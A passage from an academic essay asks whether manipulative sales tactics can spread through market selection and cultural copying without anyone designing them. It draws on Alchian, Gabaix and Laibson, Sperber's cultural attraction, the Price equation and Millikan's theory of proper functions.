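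Hanson and Kysar go further, saying that firms will exploit biases that psychologists have not discovered. A psychologist usually has to think of a bias before testing for it, while a seller only has to try something and notice that sales rise. They report that Campbell's knew it could sell 6 percent more soup when stores shelved the cans out of alphabetical order, because shoppers looking for tomato soup came across the clam chowder. A store could discover this if a clerk misplaced the cans and sales rose, without anyone working out the reason.

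This part of the argument is plausible but very hard to test. If nobody knows why a practice increases sales, it may exploit an unknown bias, or it may give customers something they want but have never mentioned to a researcher.

### Survival without understanding

The idea that firms can succeed without knowing why came from economics. Economists usually assumed that firms maximize their profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot know which action will earn the most. He thought economists could still predict which kinds of firm would prosper, because only profitable firms survive, whatever their managers were thinking.

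He asked readers to imagine thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight although they were merely lucky. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, a different group will get through, and the pattern of traffic will change even though no driver has changed route.

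Alchian thought that real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting at random, and that some copy badly and find an improvement by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

Three years later the economist Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize their returns. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had calculated the angles, though he hasn't. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave roughly as if they had worked out the most profitable course, because those that didn't would be unlikely to stay in business. Hanson and Kysar applied this reasoning to manipulation. If manipulating customers is profitable, they reasoned, the surviving firms will act "as if" they had read the psychological research.

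An "as if" prediction cannot show that a tactic had no designer. A firm that stumbled on a misleading price and a firm that hired psychologists to devise one would both behave as if they understood their customers' weaknesses. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the people in each firm knew.

Hanson and Kysar's conclusion also requires a stricter test for survival than Alchian's. He insisted that firms need positive profits, not the highest possible profits. An honest shop that earns 5 percent can stay open next to a manipulative one that earns 8. For "only" the manipulators to survive, they have to push honest firms into losses, for example by charging prices that honest firms can't match.

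The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller based the argument on a different mechanism in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests but not their own. They argue that businesspeople move toward any unused chance of profit, including those created by customers' weaknesses, much as shoppers join shorter checkout lines until the lines are usually about the same length. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells rich cinnamon rolls in airports and malls, where the smell reaches people who may be trying to eat less. Akerlof and Shiller say that if its founders had not thought of this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea.

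This version works even if no firm fails, but it depends on people looking for opportunities. They needn't be malicious or know any psychology, but they do have to notice that something sells, and an entrepreneur who puts an oven where dieters will smell it probably has some idea why it works. The example also doesn't show whether a traveler who buys a roll has given in to a weakness or just likes cinnamon rolls.

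### What selection between firms requires

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticized the comparison with biology in 1952. She pointed out that the people who run firms decide what to do with some purpose, whereas animals don't choose their genes. Even Alchian's version depends on people having a purpose, because firms that did not care about making money would not compete in the way he described. Firms can also deliberately change the conditions in which they operate.

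Penrose's objection rules out treating a market as if no one in it makes choices. It is weaker against the claim that nobody planned the manipulation. A manager can deliberately copy a competitor's page to increase profit without having thought about how the page affects customers' judgment. Darwin's breeder of pointers likewise chose his dogs on purpose, without intending to change the breed. But Penrose's point means that explaining how tactics are selected cannot replace investigating what managers believed and wanted.

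Competition between firms can select a tactic only if some firms use it and others don't, and if that difference lasts long enough to affect how well they do. If every shop changes its checkout page each month, no single version determines which shops survive. Profits must also depend on the tactic. A shop with cheap suppliers may thrive even though its countdown timer drives customers away.

Selection of this kind is also slow. Suppose that manipulative firms own a tenth of an industry's capital and earn 10 percent a year, while honest firms own the rest and earn 8 percent. If all the firms reinvest everything they earn, the manipulative ones will need about 120 years to own half of the capital, which is longer than most sales tactics or firms last.

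Copying is much faster. If honest firms notice their rivals' success and adopt the tactic, it can take over in a year or two. But the economist Sidney Winter criticized Alchian for saying too little about how successful behavior gets passed on. A firm that doesn't know what made it profitable may fail to repeat it, and its competitors may copy the wrong thing. They are most likely to copy a tactic they can see, such as a timer or a notice about low stock. A manager who copies one of these has at least looked at it, so when a tactic spreads by copying, somebody is more likely to have understood its effect.

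A practice's long life also doesn't prove that it was any good, because when enough firms try enough tactics, some tactics will last for decades by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

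The cigarette industry, Hanson and Kysar's main case, only partly fits their theory. In a companion article, Hanson and Kysar (1999) surveyed marketing in supermarkets, gas stations and elsewhere, then turned to cigarettes as the business that had depended most on manipulation. They concluded that manufacturers had increased demand and made smoking seem less dangerous, which supports the claim that manipulation can be profitable for a very long time. But they attributed this to decades of sophisticated marketing and public relations, planned by people who had studied their customers. They also mentioned that the brewer Anheuser-Busch relied on a long psychological study of why people drink. These cases show firms responding to a commercial incentive, but provide little evidence about whether it also affects firms that don't realize they are manipulating customers.

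### How markets can punish manipulation

Customers who feel cheated can go elsewhere. Hanson and Kysar themselves cite Richard Thaler's observation that the most popular restaurant in town could raise its prices on busy nights and still fill every table. It usually doesn't, because regular customers would think the price unfair and might not come back.

Thaler also described ways around this restraint. A seller can print a high "suggested retail price" so that the actual price looks reasonable. Agents sell Super Bowl tickets in packages with flights and a hotel, which makes the price of the seat harder to see. Movie theaters sell candy in sizes that customers rarely find elsewhere, so the prices are hard to compare. Repeat business therefore mainly discourages high prices that customers notice.

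Reputation protects customers only if they discover the trick, know which seller was responsible, and can buy from another seller next time. These conditions are more likely to hold for a neighborhood bakery than for a tourist restaurant, or for a shop whose "Only 2 left" notice the customer never has reason to doubt. Regulators can step in where customers can't, as the Federal Trade Commission did over Amazon Prime, but usually only after a practice has been profitable for years.

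Some scholars draw a much more favorable conclusion from Alchian. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, argue that apparent defects in successful firms, such as bureaucracy and conservatism, may limit the effects of bias, and that their persistence is strong evidence of this. *Nudging in an Evolving Marketplace* extends the idea to sales practices, using evidence from consumer financial products. It argues that firms in a market must satisfy their customers or risk failure, and that the arrangements that survive tend to reduce bias.

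So the same reasoning has led to opposite predictions. Evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of profit maximization had already both claimed Alchian's article as their own, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009). A practice's survival shows at most that it was profitable enough. A bank might keep an automatic payment plan because it helps forgetful customers avoid late fees, or keep a confusing fee schedule because it makes customers pay more. To find out which kind of practice is more common, researchers would have to measure how customers fared under each.

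### Why an honest rival may gain nothing

In a 2006 model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, a firm can't win over a competitor's exploited customers by exposing how they are being exploited. The model covers products with a low basic price and expensive extras that some customers don't think about beforehand, such as a printer that needs expensive ink.

Suppose a town has many competing hotels. Each spends $100 per guest, including parking and breakfast. The hotels charge $40 for these extras but don't mention it in their advertisements. Half of the guests forget about the extras when they choose a hotel and later pay for them. The other half know about the charge and avoid it by parking down the street and bringing their own breakfast, though they would pay $10 to avoid the inconvenience.

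Competition drives the advertised rate down to $80. At that price a hotel collects $80 from every guest and $40 more from half of them, an average of $100, so it just breaks even. Now a new hotel offers everything for $100 and tells the public what the others are doing.

| | Hotels with hidden charges | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $80 | $100 |
| Cost to a guest who forgets the extras | $120 | $100 |
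| Cost to a guest who avoids the extras, counting the nuisance | $90 | $100 |

Guests who haven't heard the warning still see $80 against $100 and pick the cheaper rate. Those who have heard it learn how to stay at the other hotels for the equivalent of $90. Neither group has a reason to choose the honest hotel, which has paid for advertising that helps guests get a better deal from its competitors. If it charges less than $100, it loses money on every room.

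Careful guests stay with the hotels that hide the charge only if the discount is worth more to them than the nuisance of avoiding the extras. The hidden charge brings in an average of $20 per guest, and hotels competing for guests pass this on as a lower room rate, which outweighs a $10 nuisance. If the nuisance were equivalent to $30, the room rate and the nuisance would total $110, and a careful guest would prefer the honest hotel. The same would happen if only one guest in five forgot the extras, because the advertised rate would then be $92 and the total, with the $10 nuisance, would be $102.

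Gabaix and Laibson's model gives a reason, missing from Alchian's argument, why an honest firm might not survive beside manipulative ones that are no richer than it is. The first hotel to hide its charges may have made extra money, but once the others followed, competition passed that gain to the careful guests. A hotel that stopped hiding its charges would still lose its customers, so every manager in town could dislike the practice and continue it anyway.

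Hotel managers presumably know that they are leaving a charge out of the advertisement, so hotels are a poor example of a tactic that no one planned. The arithmetic would be the same, though, if they had just copied the usual way of quoting prices. It also doesn't apply to every kind of manipulation. A customer who learns that a shop's "Only 2 left" notice is false gains nothing by staying with that shop unless its prices are lower. If they aren't, an honest competitor can profit from telling him.

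### Testing on each customer

Most of the tactics that Hanson and Kysar discuss treat all customers alike. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), Calo thought this had kept the problem small. A shopper might pay a little too much or buy something on impulse, and the firm's gain was also small. He expected that to change as people bought more through screens, because a firm that runs a website can record what each visitor does, alter almost anything the visitor sees, and choose when to send an offer.

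Calo described how a firm could look for weaknesses in its sales records without starting from psychology. Software would search millions of purchases for times when customers departed from their usual behavior, and mark the departures that were profitable. In one of his hypothetical examples, people pay more for silver jewelry after a power outage. The firm could then advertise jewelry during the next outage without anyone explaining the connection. This illustrates Hanson and Kysar's claim about undiscovered biases, though some of the patterns such a search found would be coincidences.

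Calo also drew on research by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues into "persuasion profiling", which matches the style of an appeal to the person. Someone who tends to follow others sees a toothpaste described as a best seller, while someone who worries about missing out sees the same toothpaste offered "while supplies last". Good salespeople have always adjusted their pitch to each customer, and advertisers have long reached millions of people with a single message. Calo thought it was new to do both at once, which he called "the systemization of the personal".

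Profiling could preserve tactics that might lose an ordinary A/B test. Such a test picks one version for everyone, so a scarcity notice that annoys most visitors may lose. A firm that chooses a message for each customer can keep the notice and show it only to the people who respond. Those who would have seen through it and complained never encounter it, so the notice does less damage to the firm's reputation. This selection happens inside one firm, so it doesn't require competitors to copy the tactic or go out of business.

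But a single customer makes too few purchases for a firm to detect a small effect. The firm has to pool the records of people who seem alike, or use only tactics with large effects.

Calo acknowledged that he was partly speculating. His early signs included a patent application for advertising based on behavioral economics and Facebook's hiring of a persuasion researcher, but neither shows that a company was using the method on its customers. He also pointed out that firms have strong reasons to please people, and that a website that adapts to a visitor's eyesight uses much the same technology as one that manipulates. He therefore wanted the law to intervene only where the interests of firm and customer clearly diverge.

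He expected competition to make restraint more expensive. A firm gives up little by refusing a tactic that adds a few cents to each sale, but much more if the tactic is powerful and its rivals have fewer scruples. What its managers know will depend partly on what they set the software to do. They have planned the manipulation if they set it to find the moments when each customer is least able to resist, but software set only to raise sales may find the same moments without their knowledge.

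## Cultural attraction as a rival explanation

The arguments about competition and A/B tests rest on the assumption that a tactic becomes common because people keep or copy its successful versions more than the others. It could also become common because the people who pass it on keep changing it in the same way. Suppose a trainee car salesman overhears a colleague's closing line, remembers only the gist, and makes it more urgent when he uses it himself. If most trainees do this, urgent closing lines will become more common even if they sell no more cars than calm ones.

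The French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber developed this idea in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture* and called it cultural attraction. He was arguing partly against the theory of memes, according to which tunes, ideas and fashions copy themselves in people's minds much as genes do in cells.

### Rebuilding instead of copying

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, point out that people seldom copy for its own sake and copy only as closely as their purpose requires. A child who wants to tie her own shoes imitates every step, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his taste from the start. When a lecturer misspells a word, students write it correctly in their notes because they already know how to spell it, so the correct spelling spreads instead of the error.

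If people changed a story or custom at random, it would soon become unrecognizable. Claidière and colleagues think that many last because people with similar minds, languages or surroundings change them in similar ways. Children hear "red" applied to many shades, yet they settle on nearly the same typical red because they perceive colors alike. A form that the changed versions converge on is called an attractor. Sperber warned that calling something an attractor does not explain it. Researchers still have to find what pushes the changes toward that form, which might be a habit of perception, a rule of the language or, in the case of fish hooks, the kind of fish people catch locally.

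A form can overtake its rival in this way even if people copy both equally often. Claidière and colleagues imagine an English-speaking community that has borrowed the Latin word "data". At first, only one utterance in a thousand is "day-ta", and the rest are "dah-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But people who hear "dah-ta" often change it to "day-ta", which fits the sounds of English better, so each "dah-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta". The reverse change is rare, with only one "dah-ta" for every ten uses of "day-ta". After 40 steps of the simulation, 86 percent of utterances are "day-ta".

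Claidière and colleagues use "attraction" for any process that tends to make some forms more common. For them, selection is the special case in which a form spreads mainly by leading to more of the same form, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two made a form common. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, call this the extended sense. They prefer a narrow sense that covers only the changes people make to what they pass on. Attraction can compete with selection as an explanation only in this narrow sense.

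### Splitting the change in two

An equation published in 1970 by the American geneticist George Price separates the two causes:

change in the average of z = cov(ω, z) + E<sub>ω</sub>(Δz).

Here z is the trait of interest, and ω is the number of offspring an individual leaves, divided by the population average. The first term is the covariance between z and ω, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E<sub>ω</sub> is an average in which parents with more offspring count for more.

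In *Cultural selection* (2024), Lewens illustrates the equation with running speed in deer. If fast deer leave more fawns and every fawn runs exactly as fast as its parents, the whole change appears in the first term, which measures selection. The whole change appears in the second term if fast and slow deer leave equally many fawns but better food makes every fawn faster than its parents. For headlines, the second term measures what writers change when they make a new headline from an old one.

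Suppose 200 of 1,000 headlines have a curiosity gap and the other 800 are plain. Let z be 1 for a curiosity headline and 0 for a plain one. The average of z is then the share of curiosity headlines, which starts at 20 percent.

1. Writers make one new headline from each plain one and an average of 1.1 from each curiosity headline. If they copy the style exactly, they produce 800 plain headlines and 220 curiosity headlines, and the share rises to 220/1,020, or 21.6 percent. The selection term is therefore 1.6 percentage points.
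2. Editors then turn 10 percent of the new plain headlines into curiosity headlines and 5 percent of the new curiosity headlines into plain ones. This adds 80 curiosity headlines and removes 11, which leaves 289 of 1,020, or 28.3 percent. The transformation term is 6.8 points.

About four-fifths of the rise comes from rewriting. If writers had copied both styles equally often, rewriting alone would have raised the share to 27 percent. An observer who saw only the totals might conclude that curiosity headlines had been very successful, when most of the new ones were plain headlines that editors had rewritten.

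The transformation term can also include careless changes that favor neither style. If editors changed 5 percent of the headlines in each style to the other, the share of curiosity headlines would still rise to 24.4 percent, because there are more plain headlines to change. To show attraction, researchers would have to find that editors change plain headlines into curiosity headlines at a higher rate than the reverse.

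If these rates never changed, selection alone would eventually make nearly every headline a curiosity headline, but their share would take 15 rounds to pass one half. With rewriting alone, the share would pass one half in seven rounds and then level off at two-thirds, where editors rewrite as many headlines in one direction as in the other. With both causes, the share would settle at about 76 percent. If all the headlines were plain at the start, selection alone would change nothing because there would be no curiosity headlines to favor, but editors would turn a tenth of the plain ones into curiosity headlines in the first round.

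### Stories passed along a chain

In a transmission-chain experiment, as in the children's game of telephone, one person reads a story and rewrites it from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. In the usual design each version goes to exactly one person, so a good version has no more successors than a bad one. Any trend in the stories must come from what people leave out, add or alter.

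*The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) reported on 92 chains of four people who passed along a story containing clearly positive and clearly negative events. The negative events survived more often. A Cognition and Culture journal-club post of the same title adds that the story also contained ambiguous events, which people interpreted more and more negatively as the story moved down the chain.

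Seeing the original again may not stop this. Neuroscience News' *Bad News Becomes Hysteria in Crowds* describes chains of people passing along messages that began with balanced information about either a frightening topic or a less frightening one. The messages contained more negative statements the further they traveled, especially when the topic was frightening. In some chains, people saw the balanced original again, but their messages were no less biased. A writer with a competitor's page open may therefore still shift its tone when he writes his own.

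Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared retelling a story with sharing it unchanged, as people do online. He used three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one story, a disease spread through a hospital either through contaminated feces in the toilets or through people touching each other. In the other two, the detail made one version more negative or more threatening. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in 360 chains of three, and coders counted how many of the original pieces of information survived. People preserved more of the negative and threatening versions than of the neutral ones, but the disgusting detail made no clear difference.

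Acerbi then asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories. Half of them imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends. The negative version had nearly twice the odds of a yes in both groups. The threatening version had no clear advantage in either, and people in the anonymous group were less willing to share the disgusting version than its neutral counterpart.

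Threat helped only when people had to reconstruct the story, as expected if attraction works through memory and retelling. But the evidence for a difference is weak, because only one story represented each kind of content and nobody actually shared anything. The estimates for threat in the sharing experiment also pointed in the same direction as those in the chains, though they were too uncertain to count as an effect. Acerbi cautiously suggests that online sharing may favor such content less than oral retelling does.

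In an earlier study by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas, which Acerbi and Mesoudi review, selection seems, by contrast, to have had a larger effect than changes made in retelling. When people retold urban legends in chains, the disgusting parts survived better than the milder ones, but some mild material remained at the end. When people could only choose which stories to read and pass on, they again favored disgusting material, and no mild material was left by the end.

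None of these experiments used salespeople or headline writers, and a frightening story isn't necessarily manipulative. But the experiments show that people can change a text in a consistent direction without being rewarded for it.

### Where sellers copy and where they rebuild

After the hypothetical shop's test, software shows every visitor the same "Only 2 left" message. Nobody retells it, so the transformation term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change in what visitors see. The same is nearly true of a plug-in that puts one vendor's notice on hundreds of sites. John Patterson's salesmen came close to exact copying by learning their sales talk word for word. Claidière and colleagues claim that people rebuild what they learn, but they mention rote learning as a rare exception.

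Most headlines leave more room for attraction. An Upworthy writer could not reuse "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" for a story about school lunches. He had to decide why it had worked and write a new headline based on that idea, and his own taste would affect the result. The test copied one winning headline exactly, but the style passed from article to article through writers' memories. Memory and taste can also affect a sales technique that a trainee picks up by watching, or a fundraising email that a campaign writer models on a rival's.

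Sharing on social media is normally exact too. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study of texts that asked Facebook users to copy and paste them by hand instead of pressing a button. About 11 percent of the copies contained a change. Some changes were slips, but others shifted the text in a particular direction. One text said that no one should die because they can't afford health insurance, and conservatives changed it to say that no one should die because the government was involved in health care.

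How closely people copy may also depend on how well they understand what they are copying. In an experiment that Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, adults watched someone get a reward out of a box through a series of actions, some of them useless. They left out the useless actions when the box was transparent and another participant demonstrated, but copied everything when the box was opaque or the experimenter demonstrated. Acerbi and Mesoudi suspect that people generally copy a technique more faithfully when they cannot see how it works.

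If this holds for selling, a shopkeeper who doesn't know why a rival's page works will tend to copy all of it, while one who thinks he knows will keep the main point and rewrite the rest. Selection would then be most likely to shape the tactics that people understand least. Procedures that fail unless every step is right, such as Acerbi and Mesoudi's example of tying a Windsor knot, also leave little room for rebuilding. Low-balling may be similar, since its effect shrank or vanished when a new person announced the higher cost.

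Attraction can involve foresight. Claidière and colleagues count it as attraction when fishermen picture how a hook will work before they make it. Similarly, an editor may rewrite a plain headline because he expects a curiosity gap to bring clicks. Another editor may make the same change because the new headline sounds livelier, without considering its effect on readers. Only the second editor's headline could be designerless. If rewriting explains most of a tactic's spread, the claim that the tactic has an etiological function is also weaker, because such a function depends on past selection.

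### The selectionist reply

Acerbi and Mesoudi deny that selectionists had overlooked attraction. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 mathematical models of culture already included "guided variation", in which people improve or alter what they have learned and pass on the altered version. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this identical to narrow attraction. They think the two camps disagree mainly about emphasis, and that the balance between copying and rebuilding varies between kinds of culture.

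Joseph Henrich and Boyd had made a bolder reply with a model in which selection always determines the outcome. They imagined people who believe either that the moon has intentions or that it is a lump of rock. Mixed views are unstable, so anyone who learns one soon drifts to the nearer extreme. If people are slightly more inclined to learn from those who hold the rock theory, everyone ends up believing it, even when the pull toward the other extreme is much stronger. Strong attraction makes selection more effective because it sorts people into two clear types.

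Claidière and Sperber replied that two assumptions build the conclusion into the model. The belief that selection favors sits exactly at one of the attractors, and no one ever escapes an attractor's pull. If people instead most admire a mixed view, selection can determine which extreme the population reaches, but it cannot keep the population at the mixed view. If people sometimes escape, the result depends on the relative strength of selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply more convincing, though they are closer to Henrich and Boyd's tradition.

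The first point could apply to headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that readers clicked most on headlines that were neither very vague nor very concrete. If writers tended either to tell the whole story or to withhold nearly everything, their headlines could settle at one of those extremes even though readers preferred something in between. Nobody has shown that writers have these tendencies, but a style's popularity alone could not rule them out.

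Whether a change counts as selection or attraction can also depend on the size of the unit. Acerbi and Mesoudi illustrate this with a chain experiment in which social stories survived and other stories disappeared. The collection of stories changed as people passed it on, which looks like transformation, but the individual stories that survived barely changed, which looks like selection. Similarly, an editor who cuts the last five words of a headline has changed the headline, but he has also kept some phrases and dropped another. Acerbi and Mesoudi think researchers can use either description, provided they say which unit they are counting.

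### Combining the two, and a warning about the equation

Lewens argues for using both explanations. He compares attraction to the way an animal's development makes some variations more likely than others. Biologists can study which variations tend to arise and still use natural selection to explain which ones spread. Likewise, attraction helps explain which sales lines people come up with, and selection helps explain which ones last.

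Attraction can also produce some of the effects that people usually credit to selection. Lewens imagines two designs of ship's compass, one of which works better and is easier to figure out. Sailors who see the better design can build something like it without copying it closely, so it becomes common. If a small change to that design would make a still better compass, the design's spread makes that improvement more likely, because more people are in a position to stumble on it. A sales pitch could develop the same way. Once hundreds of salespeople have worked out some version of a limited-time offer, one of them is more likely to hit on a more effective version, whether or not the earlier versions spread because they sold well.

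Lewens is more skeptical about applying Price's equation to culture. The equation requires researchers to count a parent's offspring without looking at whether the offspring resemble it. Biologists can usually do this, because a slow fawn is still the offspring of the fast deer that bore it. In culture, people often decide what came from what by looking for resemblance.

He gives the example of two inventors. Shy Simon builds an excellent gadget that nobody notices. Outgoing Oswald builds a poor one that everybody sees, and many people think they can do better. They build gadgets just like Simon's, though his had no part in producing them. If Oswald's gadget counts as their parent, the equation gives strong selection for a design that no one wanted, and an even larger transformation term in the opposite direction, because no one builds that design again. If researchers don't count it as the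 parent because the later gadgets look different, they are using resemblance to decide which gadgets are parents, which the equation does not allow.

The "data" simulation has the same problem. Price's equation requires counting all the later utterances that each utterance leads to, whichever pronunciation they use. Each "dah-ta" leads to nine and each "day-ta" to 5.1, so selection favors "dah-ta", although its share falls from nearly all utterances to 14 percent. Selection appears to favor neither if we count only later utterances with the same pronunciation, because each use of either leads to five of those.

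Close resemblance can also mislead. Lewens imagines talented bakers who admire other talented bakers and invent the same good technique without copying them. Because the admirers' cakes match those of the bakers they admire, the equation attributes the improvement to selection, although the admirers' own skill produced much of it. Similarly, writers with the same training could independently produce the same urgent subject line for two campaigns, and a researcher might mistake one for a copy of the other.

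Lewens concludes that researchers should either treat cultural selection as a loose idea or apply the equation only where they can count offspring and judge resemblance separately. An A/B testing system seems to meet that condition, because it records how often it displayed each variant and whether anyone edited the text. The 1.6 and 6.8 points in the worked example would be much harder to calculate for a headline style spreading across an industry, because someone would first have to trace each new headline to the old one it came from.

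### What data would tell them apart

A rising trend alone is not enough to establish selection. Mesoudi (2021) describes selection and biased transformation as different dynamics of cultural change, but warns that they can produce the same patterns in a population and may even rely on the same emotions. Either could explain why news headlines have taken on more features of clickbait.

The shape of the trend can hint at whether selection or rewriting caused it, but can't settle the question. In the worked example, selection alone raises the share of headlines with a curiosity gap slowly at first, then faster until it reaches about half, then slowly again. Rewriting alone raises the share most in the first round and less in each later one. But rewriting would also start slowly if editors took up the habit one by one.

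Olivier Morin found that sitters in Renaissance portraits increasingly looked straight at the viewer. Individual painters did not shift toward this style during their careers, so the change came from new generations of painters. But Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that apprentices might have altered their teachers' style or chosen to copy paintings that already had a direct gaze. Records of who replaced whom could not distinguish these possibilities unless we also knew which paintings each apprentice had studied.

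News publishers could keep better records than Renaissance workshops did. For each new headline, researchers would need to know which earlier headlines the writer worked from, how those performed, and what the writer and editors changed between the first draft and publication. If selection was responsible, writers should work from the better-performing headlines more often, and the new headlines should keep the feature that set those apart. Attraction would lead even writers who never saw the results to edit headlines in the same direction.

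Researchers could test this by giving professional copywriters the same set of plain and curiosity headlines and asking them to write new ones for similar stories. Some writers would see real click rates, some would see click rates shuffled at random among the headlines, and some would see none. A shift toward curiosity gaps in the last group would be evidence of attraction, while writers copying whichever headlines had high click rates, even when the rates were shuffled, would be evidence of selection.

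## Whether market-tested tactics acquire proper functions

Getting clicks may be the function of curiosity gaps if editors copy them from headlines that got clicks. Curiosity gaps may also become common without being there to get clicks, if editors add them only because they sound livelier. Ruth Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* proposed this way of deciding what a thing is for. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a shorter version and defends it against rival theories.

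### Copying because of an effect

Roughly, a copied thing has a certain effect as its proper function if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a copy of some earlier thing, or a copy of a copy.
2. The earlier things had that effect, partly because of features that the copy shares with them.
3. The copy exists partly because the earlier things had that effect.

*Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (MacIntyre, 2015) sets out the fuller definitions from Millikan's book. One thing is a copy of another in some respect if a difference in the original would have produced the same difference in the copy. A photocopy is a copy in this sense, and so is a closing line that a trainee repeats word for word. Two copywriters who independently think of the same line have not copied each other.

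Copies that descend from the same model form what Millikan calls a reproductively established family. Hearts belong to such a family less directly, because a child's heart grows under the direction of genes copied from her mother's genes and is not itself a copy of her mother's heart. A thing's direct function is the function it has as a member of such a family. The first member has no direct function, because it had no predecessors whose effects could explain why it exists.

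The book's definition also requires that things with the feature must have produced the effect more reliably than things without it, and that this difference helps explain why more things with the feature came into existence. An A/B test compares variants in this way. But a variant that wins only by luck does not gain a function by winning, because its features made no difference. Likewise, a salesman may put a joke in his pitch to help him sell, but selling is not the joke's direct function if it never helped him sell anything.

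A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never meet an egg, but fertilizing eggs is still their function. Similarly, a headline that most people see without clicking could still have the function of attracting clicks, if writers modeled it on earlier headlines because those attracted clicks.

Millikan thinks that only a thing's history can explain why it counts as having failed. The philosopher Robert Cummins instead defines a function as what a part contributes to the working of a larger system. On his definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain in the water cycle, though they have no purpose, and a can opener that cannot open cans does not have the function of opening them. A misleading sales message has a function in Cummins's sense because it contributes to a shop's revenue. Millikan can accept this, since she elsewhere calls arguing over the one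 correct analysis of function "quite pointless". But a proper function must help explain how the message came to be on the page, and the message's contribution to revenue today does not explain that.

Millikan's theory implies that if scattered molecules came together by chance and formed an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood. Many people find this absurd, but she accepts it. She says that she is describing what functions turn out to be, not how people use the word "function", much like a chemist who says that water is H₂O. Similarly, if a random text generator happened to print "Only 2 left", the text would match a familiar sales line but would not have its function.

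### What a new thing gets from its maker

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a pattern that directs the other bees to it. A dance that sends them one mile northeast may be the first of its kind, so its function cannot come from the success of earlier dances to the same spot. It still has the function of sending bees there, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of sending bees to whatever nectar the dancer has found. Millikan calls this a derived function. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains that a new thing acquires only the functions that the mechanism behind it has yet to fulfill after producing it. Once the bee has danced, the other bees still have to fly to the nectar, and the dance's function is to get them there.

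Millikan holds that intentions also pass on their functions to what they produce. On her account, an intention to sell cash registers has the function of bringing about sales, and a sales talk composed to carry out that intention derives the same function from it. Anything people make for a purpose therefore has at least a derived function, even if it is the first of its kind or does not work.

However, an intention cannot give a tactic a function that nobody intended. The team member who added "Only 2 left" to the hypothetical shop's test wanted a fifth message that might sell, and nobody meant it to hurry customers. Its derived function is therefore selling. If hurrying customers is also a function of the message, that function must come from the message's past success.

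According to Roloff, Capraru objects that Millikan defines direct and derived functions separately and never explains what makes them the same kind of thing. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* proposes a single definition that would cover functions from both evolution and human intention. Roloff replies that every derived function depends on a direct one. The dance, for example, has its function only because natural selection shaped the mechanism that produces dances.

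### A script, a formula and a new headline

When Joseph Crane worked out his sales talk for the National Cash Register Company, it had only a derived function, which came from his intention to sell. John Patterson later ordered salesmen to memorize the talk because Crane sold so many registers, and their memorized versions were copies of it. If the talk had helped Crane sell, selling became its direct function as well. This remains uncertain because nobody isolated the talk's effect.

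The thump of the heart has no direct function, and neither does a sentence in a sales script that does nothing for sales, even if salesmen recite it with the rest of the script for decades.

A headline formula is harder to trace because people copy the pattern and change the words. A writer who imitated "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano" to sell a language course might have kept only the idea of someone about to surprise people who have laughed at him. Millikan's definition allows for this because a copy has to match its model only in certain features, and she applies the theory even to grammatical forms. The formula has a direct function if writers reused the pattern because earlier headlines that followed it had brought in orders.

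Advertisers' records make it plausible that some formulas have acquired proper functions. The evidence is weaker for the curiosity gap in news headlines, because the study of forty million headlines did not record clicks or which headlines the writers had copied.

Suppose an editor has just written the headline "A Librarian Found a Locked Box in the Basement. Then She Opened It." Nobody has clicked on it yet, so its own clicks can't explain why it exists. As a new sentence, it has at most a derived function, which comes from the editor's intention to attract readers. If she used an established curiosity-gap formula, the headline can also have the formula's direct function, just as a new hammer is for driving nails before anyone has used it. This holds even if she used the formula out of habit, without knowing how it affects readers.

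Pages bred by Ascend, the program that evolves web pages, can have both kinds of function. A newly bred page has not yet converted any visitors, so its function as a whole, converting visitors, comes from the program. But the program takes most of the page's elements, such as a button's wording, from pages that had already converted more visitors than competing pages. After a few rounds, those elements can have direct functions, although nobody at the company knows what they do to visitors.

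### Keeping without copying

A shopkeeper paints five signs and hangs each in his window for a week. He keeps the one that brought in the most customers and throws the others away. That sign survived because of its effect on customers, but it is not a copy of anything, so on Millikan's theory it has only a derived function, which comes from the shopkeeper's intention to sell.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that copying should not be necessary for having a function. He defines a function as an activity that contributed to a thing's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that one thing outlasts others because of something it does.

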